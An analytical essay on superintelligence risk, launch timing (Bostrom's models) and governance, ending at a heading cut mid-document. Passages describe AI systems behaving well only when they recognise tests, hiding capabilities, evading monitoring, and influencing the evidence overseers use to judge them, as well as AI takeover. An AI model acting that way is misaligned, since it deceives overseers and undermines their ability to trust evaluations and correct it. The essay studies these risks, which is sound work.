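Researchers can test whether one fear crowds out another. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, about 86% of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated the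 dangers of AI.

The headlines about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not fall, as it should have if worry were finite. Ratings of AI's capacity to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third could easily be due to chance. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

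One result points the other way. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of that many tests would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone. After they corrected for this, the result just missed significance, and the larger third study found no such drop.

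The experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about O'Sullivan's main worry, because survey respondents can rate every danger highly, while parliaments have limited time for debate and foundations have limited money. Five headlines are also much less exposure than years of news coverage. To test that worry, researchers would have to compare how governments and donors divided their time and money before and after extinction became a common topic.

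Price thinks separating the two kinds of risk is inefficient, because the same institutions will have to regulate both and early decisions about AI limit later ones. People who fear extinction may also have a practical reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine exponential growth.

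## How much risk is worth accepting, and how long is worth waiting?

Delaying superintelligence might give researchers time to make it safer, but people would go on dying in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might find cures that prevent many of these deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs those deaths against the risk of catastrophe and concludes that people alive today should often accept a high risk. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, whereas critics have compared it to Russian roulette.

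The paper takes a person-affecting view, in which only the interests of people who already exist matter. In the impersonal view, the interests of everyone who might come to exist matter too, which leads to a very different answer.

### Launching now or never

Suppose people have 40 more years to live on average. Bostrom assumes that an aligned superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when:

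(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. The general condition is:

x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

Here m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates without and with superintelligence, and q0 and q1 are the quality of a year of life in each case. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life expectancy, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%, or to 67% if life also became twice as good.

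### How long a delay is worth

Launching later may be better than either choice if safety research is reducing the risk. Let P be the risk today and s the proportion by which it falls each year. Waiting a year raises the chance of success by s × P. But a share m0 of the population dies during that year, and those people lose the 1 − P chance they had of a very long life. Waiting is therefore worthwhile while s × P is greater than m0 × (1 − P), or in other words while:

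P/(1 − P) > m0/s

(This leaves out the value of the extra year itself, which is small next to 1,400.)

A remaining life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a death rate of 2.5% a year. If the risk falls by 10% a year, m0/s is 0.25, so people should wait until the risk, P, is 20%. When the risk is 50%, waiting another year adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success, while the chance of dying during that year takes away only 1.25 points. At 20%, the gain and the loss are both 2 points. A risk that starts at 50% takes almost nine years to fall to 20%. Bostrom's exact formula gives a wait of 9.4 years and a risk at launch of 19%.

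The table applies that formula to a starting risk of 50%.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% (already below it) | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.7 years |

The longest delays come when safety research progresses at a moderate pace, because very slow progress is not worth waiting for and very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary. If safety research achieved almost nothing, launching immediately would be best in the model even at a risk of 95%, because a 5% chance of 1,400 years of life gives an average of 70 years.

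The model overstates how many people would die during a short wait, however. At 170,000 deaths a day, just under 0.8% of the world's people die each year, not 2.5%. The 2.5% figure comes from spreading deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today will die several decades from now. With a death rate of 0.8%, the same formula gives an optimal delay of about 20 years instead of nine. The true figure would be somewhat lower, since the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

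### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Many people care less about benefits the further away they are. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice then falls from 97% to 44%. The gamble at 95% risk looks like a bad choice, because a 5% chance of 33 years is worth less than two years, compared with 18 for declining it. Bostrom's most extreme results therefore depend on giving full weight to years of life centuries away.

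People may also be unwilling to gamble with the years they have. Few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once. Bostrom represents this with a formula in which doubling a lifespan makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable, so an even chance of doubling it or dying is worth less than keeping it as it is.

The next table adds these assumptions one at a time, for a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

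| Assumptions | Delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 3% discounting | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life also twice as good after success | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Risk aversion as well | About 8.4 years | 21% |

None of these assumptions changes the delay by more than about five years. Correcting the death rate makes a larger difference than any of them.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

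Safety research may not progress at a steady pace. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can examine it, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns.

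The waiting rule shows why this favours a short pause at that point. With a death rate of 2.5%, a system with a 20% risk is worth holding back if the risk is falling by more than 10% a year. At a risk of 5%, it has to be falling by about 48% a year. Research can reduce the risk fast enough during the early burst of progress, but usually not in the slower period that follows. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, it is even worth speeding up the development of AGI to reach that early burst sooner. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

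This advice depends on the danger coming mainly at launch. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), catastrophe can also happen earlier, when a company runs a dangerous model or trains a stronger one. A pause just before launch cannot undo an earlier disaster, so rushing to reach that point carries a risk that Bostrom's model omits.

Gan also asks what a regulator could promise without knowing how productive safety research is. The regulator wants to keep the risk of catastrophe to about 1% a month and to delay development by no more than a year, in case a rival catches up. In Gan's main scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% risk of catastrophe. By the end, the monthly risk would be 57 times the limit, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the company uses all its computing power for safety research,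 so the work would take at least 17 of the 30 months that a one-year delay allows. If the research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy could keep both promises.

Under one policy in the model, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development plan. Because computing power quadruples each year, a company that starts the plan a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power for it instead of half, and can use the rest for safety. Even at the lowest productivity for which this policy works, it reduces the risk to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of the company's services over five years. The inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements, but in the model a pause is clearly worth much more if the company uses the spare computing power for safety research.

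### Learning the risk from tests

So far, whoever decides on the launch has known the risk, but in another of Bostrom's models nobody knows it. When AGI becomes available, its risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, with an average of 50%. Researchers test the system each time they have reduced its risk by another fifth. Its chance of failing each test equals its risk at the time.

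If the system passed a test at the start, the average estimate of its risk would fall from 50% to about 20%. If it failed, the estimate would rise to about 80%. The best plan is therefore to launch soon if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it keeps failing, rather than to fix a launch date in advance. These tests are good at identifying terrible systems but bad at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% risk, because systems with those risks pass 90% and 80% of the time, respectively.

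The model also assumes that every test provides new evidence. But a system that behaved well whenever it recognised a test could pass all of them, so ten passes would provide little more evidence than one.

### Why the old and the young differ

A person with little time left has more to lose from waiting. For an 80-year-old who can expect nine more years, the yearly death rate in the model is about 11%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch under the formula is immediately for the 80-year-old, and after about 13 years for a 20-year-old who can expect 60 more years. The model again spreads deaths evenly, so 13 years is too short for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, who has very little chance of dying in the next two decades.

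People who are sick or poor also have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Bostrom therefore argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worst-off should accept more risk. Someone who thinks life beyond about 70 adds little would conclude the opposite, because the young would then have the most to lose. Bostrom replies that people value old age less mainly because it often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove.

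### Counting future generations

Bostrom had taken the impersonal view in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He estimated that if people could settle our local supercluster of galaxies, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential human lives. Avoiding extinction still matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. Even a long delay would lose only a tiny share of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of it, as much as reducing existential risk by one percentage point would save in expectation.

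The waiting rule can show how far apart the two views are. On the impersonal view, m0 is the share of humanity's future lost with each year of waiting, rather than the death rate of individuals. If the only loss is one year out of a billion, people should wait until the risk from superintelligence is about 1 in 100 million. But nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and other dangers could also end humanity during the wait. If together they have a 0.1% chance of doing so each year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk from superintelligence falls to about 0.9%. The table compares the results for a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

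| Whose interests count | Loss from a year's wait | Launch when risk reaches | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now, in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 19% | 9 years |
| People alive now, at today's death rate | 0.8% | 6% | 20 years |
| Everyone, with other dangers | 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years |
| Everyone, with no other dangers | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million | 170 years |

Safety research could hardly keep up that pace for 170 years, so the last row is only an illustration. But the choice of whose interests count matters far more than discounting or risk aversion.

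Even modest concern for later generations makes a large difference. One reader of the 2026 paper suggested assuming that living people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for everyone who comes after them. In the basic model, this assumption extends the delay from nine years to almost 20 and reduces the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

The 2026 paper is also less of a reversal than it may seem. In 2003, Bostrom had already pointed out that anyone who cares only about existing people has to balance safety against speed, because those people must live long enough to benefit.

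### Growth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) studies a similar choice between survival and income by imagining an AI that each year makes people 10% richer but has a 1% chance of ending humanity. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk is therefore equivalent to losing about 6% of a year's consumption, less than the 10% gain. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption, and they should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

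How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people who already have a lot. Economists measure this with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and people should use the AI for 40 years. They end up 55 times richer if they survive, but have a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not use the AI at all for either value of γ.

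Jones's second model has a single risk at the start, as Bostrom's does. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth a year | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, money can't raise well-being past a certain limit, so even infinite wealth is worth only a small risk of extinction. Halving the death rate is worth a much larger risk because it gives people more years of life, which extinction would take away. The argument for accepting a large risk therefore depends much more on medicine than on wealth.

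Caring more about the distant future usually lowers the acceptable risk, but longer lives can reverse this effect. With γ at 2, discounting the future very little lowers the highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7% to 3% if the death rate stays the same, but raises it to 91% if the death rate halves. Jones explains this by imagining a world where the same number of people are born every year. If AI doubled their lifespans, the population would also double, and someone who added up everyone's well-being would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction. This assumes that the choice is between AI now and never. If people could have the same longer lives after a few more decades of safety research, a longtermist would have no reason to take such a risk.

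Jones also assumes that humanity is safe if it does not use the AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, drop that assumption. They distinguish state risk, which comes from living with technologies that already exist, from transition risk, which comes from developing new ones. State risk builds up over time. If a stage of technology has a 0.2% risk of catastrophe per year and lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 10%, and passing through it in 25 years would roughly halve that. Staying at that stage forever would make a catastrophe almost certain.

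Growth may also reduce risk by making people willing to spend more on safety. Risk would then rise while societies were still fairly poor and fall once they were rich, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. As Harris explains, Thorstad considers this the best argument for expecting the time of perils to end. But he objects that Aschenbrenner's original model from 2020 makes consumption the source of danger, when technology is a more plausible one. The newer model makes risk depend on technology, which partly answers his objection. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises the different problem that if an AI's values became fixed before anyone noticed the danger, people might never take measures to reduce it.

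Much of the danger from superintelligence is transition risk, which speed does less to reduce. If each new experiment has its own fixed risk, doing the experiments sooner does not change the total risk. If experiments are more dangerous when people do many at once, going faster raises the total. For example, if doubling the pace quadruples the yearly risk, the total risk doubles even though development takes half as long. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that growth may be too fast beyond some point, but maintain that the safest rate is above zero whenever there is any state risk.

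Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 results do not amount to a case for racing to build superintelligence. The results concern a "sector-neutral acceleration", in which all technology advances faster, including vaccines and other protections. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also find that faster progress can increase the total risk if safety policy follows its own timetable. Laws and treaties seem to fit that description, since governments rarely write them faster when a technology speeds up.

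### Objections to Bostrom's paper

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom replaces people's actual preferences with a calculation about their well-being. Häggström thinks most ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000, but he cites no survey, so this is a guess. He also points out that Bostrom never discusses consent. The comparison with surgery fails here because a patient decides whether to have an operation, whereas a company that launched a superintelligence would be deciding for everyone. A higher average life expectancy does not answer this objection, and Häggström wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before any launch.

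An average also doesn't show who benefits. Suppose a project was certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so the project would be worthwhile under the now-or-never model, though hardly anyone would approve of it. The model also leaves out outcomes worse than death. If a dictator used superintelligence to keep people alive in misery for 1,400 years, the outcome would be far worse than extinction.

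Several readers asked why the paper pays so little attention to medical progress without superintelligence. Bostrom does consider it, using the example of treatments that will cut age-related deaths by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then lead to fewer of these deaths than waiting ten years at today's rate, since five years at the full rate and 45 at a tenth of it are equivalent to 9.5 years at the full rate. In the basic model, if the death rate were already 90% lower, the nine-year delay would grow to about 32 years. But Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such treatments are, so his main results leave them out. In an online discussion of the paper, he agreed that better longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but noted that progress has been slow so far.

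Other readers said that people care about their descendants and humanity's survival, not just their own lifespans. The paper's answer is that people also love their parents and grandparents, so the effects of such concern on timing roughly cancel out. That works for living relatives, but not for people not yet born. Suppose everyone became infertile but lived happily to old age. On the paper's version of the person-affecting view, little would be wrong with this beyond the distress it caused, yet most people would surely consider it a disaster. Bostrom replied that governments still behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than about all possible future people. He is probably right, but a government can give future people much less weight than present ones and still give them some, and the calculation with 10% of life expectancy shows how much even a small weight matters.

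Bostrom's most general reply is that he wanted to work out what one moral view implies, so that people could later combine it with others, and that the paper is not an all-things-considered verdict. In it, he declines to recommend any policy and warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. Häggström calls the paper's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" and argues that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to study first. Working out one view at a time is normal in philosophy, and the paper's subtitle does mention "existing people". But Bostrom also states in the abstract, without any such condition, that developing superintelligence "is not like playing Russian roulette", and a hurried policymaker could easily take that as advice.

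Häggström's title is unfair in one respect, because waiting is sometimes the best choice in the models. Irving puts the risk of extinction at about 50%. If he also expected safety research to reduce that risk by 10% a year, the optimal wait under Bostrom's formula would be nine years.

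## What would governance have to do that it cannot do now?

Bostrom's models assume that someone can estimate the risk from a superintelligence, choose when to launch it and make everyone else wait. No government or company can do all three today, and governance would have to do more than control the launch.

### The tasks

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid progress to bring a series of "grand challenges", developments that force people to make important, hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. One is the risk that AI takes over. Others include takeover by the people who control the AI, new weapons, the treatment of digital minds, claims to resources in space, and AI's power to distort or improve what whole societies believe. MacAskill and Moorhouse are arguing against many people who expect superintelligence and think everything depends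 on alignment, because an aligned AI would solve all the other problems and a misaligned one would leave humanity without control for good.

Existing institutions are poorly prepared for AI-assisted coups and biological weapons. Coups often fail because soldiers refuse orders, but an automated army might obey. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 but has no inspectors, and inspecting governments would not be enough if AI allowed small groups to make such weapons.

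The law could give digital minds too few rights or too many. If some AI systems can suffer and the law treats them all as property, companies could mistreat enormous numbers of them. But if every AI system had a vote, a company running a million copies of one system could outvote a large city. In space, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 stops governments from claiming territory, but countries still disagree about whether companies may own what they mine. That dispute would matter a great deal if robots could build more robots there, though it matters little now because almost nobody can mine anything in space.

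### Which tasks can wait?

An aligned superintelligence could presumably help with all this. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can be left until one exists, but they give several reasons why others cannot wait.

Some dangers will come before superintelligence, and an AI system could help someone design a dangerous virus long before then. Some solutions, such as reforming a slow institution, take years to put in place, and early decisions can set precedents. Utah, for example, passed a law in 2024 that prevents its courts and agencies from recognising AI as a legal person, and later lawmakers may find it easier to keep that rule than to reopen the question.

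Other opportunities disappear once people know who is winning. Suppose two countries are equally likely to win an AI race, and each values complete control at 100, an equal share of power at 80 and no power at 0. Racing is worth 50 to each on average, so both should prefer to share. If one later has a 90% chance of winning, racing is worth 90 to it, so it should prefer to race. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want countries to agree on sharing power before an intelligence explosion begins.

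People can also affect how soon they get good advice from AI, and who gets it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI, and keeping the best systems available to many groups. If only a president's office had them, courts and opposition parties would be at a serious disadvantage.

The table applies these reasons to each task.

| Task | What should come first | What could probably wait |
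|---|---|---|
| Checking safety | Tests that work before launch | Detailed standards for later systems |
| Preventing a seizure of power | Agreements to share power, and wide access to AI | Redesigning constitutions in full |
| New weapons | Defences against engineered viruses | Rules for weapons nobody has invented |
| Digital minds | Temporary protection against obvious cruelty | Voting and property rights |
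| Space | A temporary ban on claiming other star systems | Deciding how to divide them |
| Consent | Agreeing who may approve a launch | Deciding how to represent people not yet born |

Most entries in the middle column are temporary or easy to change, because permanent rules made now could be badly wrong. Nobody knows whether any AI system can suffer, so a final decision now on the rights of digital minds would be little better than a guess. Checking safety is the task people should be least willing to leave to an aligned superintelligence, because they would first have to know that it was aligned.

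### Speed

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They had already discussed the subject for 13 years, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Experts now have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

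AI changed greatly during those talks. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the computing power used in leading training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, it would grow about 300-million-fold in 13 years and another 20-fold during the two years of drafting. If technology advanced ten times as fast, as in the compressed century they describe, 150 years' worth of inventions would arrive during 15 years of diplomacy.

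Slow procedures are only part of the reason. The United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules, so more meetings would probably not have produced a treaty. Governments can move much faster when they want the same thing. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took less than two weeks to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. But they had been negotiating on and off since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them all nine months earlier. AI could draft and translate a treaty in minutes, but it could not make unwilling governments agree to it.

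### The Collingridge dilemma

Acting earlier would help with speed, but people know least about a technology when it is new. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can tell what needs to change. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

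Chemists introduced CFCs around 1930 as unusually safe gases for refrigerators. In 1974 two other chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, but by then factories were making hundreds of thousands of tonnes a year. Governments agreed to restrict CFCs in 1987, and the ozone hole over Antarctica will probably not close until the 2060s. This was one of the great successes of international regulation, and it worked because the damage was slow enough for governments to stop and the ozone layer could recover.

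The evidence dilemma described earlier is about the risks of acting too soon or too late. Collingridge argues that people also lose the ability to act as they wait. Suppose a government has a 20% chance of choosing the right rule today, 50% in five years and 80% in ten. Its chance of being able to enforce a rule falls from 90% today to 60% in five years and 20% in ten. The chance of doing both is 18% today, 30% in five years and 16% in ten, so it should wait five years. But if AI companies gained power so quickly that the chance of enforcement in five years was only 20%, the chance of success then would be 10%. The government would do better to act today, even though it would probably choose the wrong rule.

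Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies and policies that they could easily correct once they found a mistake, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. For example, a hospital can switch off its AI only if it still has enough doctors to work without it. This is good advice for most uses of AI, but it doesn't help with a mistake that is immediately irreversible, which is what Bostrom fears from the first superintelligence.

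### Can people govern what they cannot understand?

Governments would also have to supervise systems far more capable than any official. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those who are governed. People can hold a government to account only if they can follow its reasons, judge its record and notice when it abuses its power.

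Rost tests this assumption on an imaginary superintelligence with a limited official role, such as checking whether countries obey a treaty. It sincerely tries to do its job, people can suspend it, and its mandate expires unless they renew it. Although the AI governs people in this case, they still have to supervise something that out-thinks them, as would anyone regulating a superintelligence.

Even this arrangement fails four of Rost's six tests. Two of the failures might have practical solutions. If one system did the whole job, a single fault could stop all of it from working, but using several systems would let them check each other. The system's role would also tend to grow, because legislatures would give it more work when it performed so well, or it would exceed its powers in a crisis and people would approve afterwards. Firm limits and independent review could slow that growth. The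 other two failures are that citizens could not understand the system's reasons or effectively challenge its decisions. Rost thinks these need new political theory.

People might be able to read every step of a superintelligence's reasoning and still not understand why it reached its decision. Disclosure would not solve that problem, though it can solve the problem of secrecy. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider predictions from COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, although its developer kept the method secret. The developer could have solved that problem by publishing the method.

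Rost also points out that several safeguards could fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor and choose a different one next time. If three independent safeguards each miss 10% of an institution's serious abuses, together they miss only 0.1%. But if all three depend on the same officials understanding what the institution is doing, and those officials are fooled 10% of the time, the three together may miss 10%.

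But regulators already supervise experts they cannot match. Few legislators could run a central bank, yet anyone can see whether inflation is close to its target. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and did not recognise how dangerous part of the plane's flight-control software was. After two crashes killed 346 people, the agency grounded the plane for 20 months, and it did not need to be better than Boeing at designing aircraft to do so.

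Regulators can manage without equal expertise when they can see the results, consult rival experts and survive mistakes. A superintelligence could undermine all three conditions. Rost warns that it might influence the statistics people use to judge it. The only rival experts might be other AI systems, which could share its faults if companies trained them in similar ways. People also might not survive the first serious mistake.

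The gap matters less where people can check an answer without understanding how it was found. For example, a computer can verify each step of a mathematical proof that no person could have discovered. Rost suggests limiting a governing AI to areas where people can judge the outcomes. This seems sensible, though it would exclude many decisions whose effects take decades to appear.

Rost's main conclusion, that the usual safeguards fail across a "radical" capability gap, is true almost by definition, because Rost calls a gap radical once overseers can no longer judge a system well enough for those safeguards to work. How capable AI has to become before people reach that point, and whether better tools could postpone it, remain open questions.

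### How far outsiders can check safety claims

Today's AI systems are much easier to supervise than a superintelligence would be, but outsiders already struggle to confirm that they are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. This conclusion rests on the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. The report even includes a review by Claude, the company's own AI.

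Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

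Reassurance that depends on a model's limited capabilities may not last long. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, a 20% chance that it is misaligned enough to try, and a 50% chance that the safeguards fail. If a catastrophe requires all three, the risk is 0.1%. If the model's successor is 50% likely to be capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 5%. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak.

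Outsiders have since gained better access. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it had the right to tell readers whether its findings depended on anything Anthropic had redacted. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence. The public knows still less and, as Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, has to presume that the company has not left out the worst.

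More access would not be enough, because the science of evaluating AI risk is immature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies premature. An accountant can check a company's books against established rules, but there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests. Outside evaluators can find gaps in a company's argument and compare it with the company's records, but they cannot yet certify that a powerful model is safe.

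### Who can consent for humanity?

Even perfect knowledge of the risk would not settle who has the right to accept it. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that knowing best gives people the right to rule. Häggström avoids this mistake by demanding that most of the world's people agree before any launch, but nobody has a way to ask them. Petitions are no substitute, because even a large one represents few people. Rost reports that more than 133,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's statement calling for action against uncontrolled superintelligence, but that is only about one person in 60,000.

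The political scientist Hélène Landemore proposes a global citizens' assembly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang. The paper begins with calls in September from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for a slower pace. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have also asked the US government to support an international slowdown. Yet the race continues because each company and each country fears that the others will not slow down.

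Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, a game based on a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4 to a hunter, a hare is worth 3, and waiting for a stag that escapes is worth nothing. A hunter should stay only if the chance that everyone else will stay is above 75%. With five other hunters acting independently, each has to be about 94% likely to stay, so a little distrust is enough to ruin the hunt even though nobody wants it to fail.

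The players therefore need reassurance more than they need a world government to force them. Landemore and Tang think reassurance requires a way to verify what each player is doing and a witness everyone trusts. Evaluators who work with the AI companies and use the companies' definitions of risk cannot reassure a rival government. An assembly that represented humanity's diversity and was independent of companies and governments might be more credible.

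This depends on the race being a stag hunt. If a government believes that superintelligence would give it a decisive advantage with a payoff of 5, it will prefer to race even when it is sure that everyone else will slow down. Reassurance would not help, and only a penalty or a change in that belief could stop it.

The assembly might also struggle to win the trust of the most powerful countries. A global lottery of 1,000 people would select about 350 from India and China and only about 40 from the United States. That would be fair, but American leaders would be unlikely to let such a body decide their AI policy. Members from authoritarian countries might be afraid to contradict their governments. Whoever chose the expert witnesses could also influence the members' decisions.

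People also don't automatically accept what an assembly decides. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that everyone outside such a body is asked to defer blindly to strangers they did not choose and cannot remove. Ireland answered this objection well by holding a referendum. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, and two-thirds of voters agreed the following year. There is no global referendum to give a world assembly the same authority. A global assembly of 100 people presented its proposals at the UN climate summit in 2021, but governments had no obligation to follow them.

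An assembly would be most useful for decisions about values, which evaluators cannot make for everyone else. Ordinary people have no special ability to judge whether the risk from a new AI system is 1% or 20%, but they can discuss how much risk they would accept and for whose benefit. Tests of an AI system also cannot show how much people owe their descendants, and in Bostrom's basic model even modest concern for later generations greatly lowers the acceptable risk.

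## What are the ways of balancing capability with governance?

Even if the world agreed on how much risk to accept, companies and governments would still need a way to stay within that limit. They could prohibit superintelligence until certain conditions hold, set limits that apply once AI gains a dangerous ability, agree on a pace with their rivals, build protective technology first, or continue developing AI while making society better able to cope with the results. The main obstacle to holding back is the fear that others will go ahead.

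### Why both sides cut safety

In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race to build the first advanced AI, in which teams can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. A disaster is more likely if the winning team took fewer precautions.

A simplified model with two developers shows the problem. Each developer chooses to be careful or hasty. A careful winner has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a hasty winner has a 30% chance. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to win, but if only one is hasty, it wins. Each developer values its own safe victory at 100, its rival's safe victory at 40 and a catastrophe at 0.

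If both developers are careful, each can expect 90% × (½ × 100 + ½ × 40), or 63. The table shows what one developer can expect in each case.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| You are careful | 63 | 28 |
| You are hasty | 70 | 49 |

The two rivals face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by cutting safety whatever the other does, so both cut it. Each ends up with a payoff of 49 instead of 63, and the risk of catastrophe triples, although both would prefer that neither cut safety.

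The result depends on how much each side minds losing. If a rival's safe victory were worth 80, each developer would get 81 when both were careful and still only 70 from rushing alone. Neither would then want to cheat a careful rival, and the race would become the stag hunt that Landemore and Tang describe, in which trust is enough for cooperation. With these numbers, the race becomes a stag hunt when a rival's safe victory is worth about 56. A believable promise to share the benefits of superintelligence could therefore partly replace a treaty.

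Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also find that extra teams and greater enmity can increase the danger. More surprisingly, the danger can also increase when teams know how far everyone has got. A team that knows its rival is level with it can see that any extra caution would lose the race, but a team that does not know how far anyone has got might be far enough ahead to be more careful and still win. Publishing capability scores could therefore make a race worse unless developers also learn how careful their rivals are.

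### What verification would change

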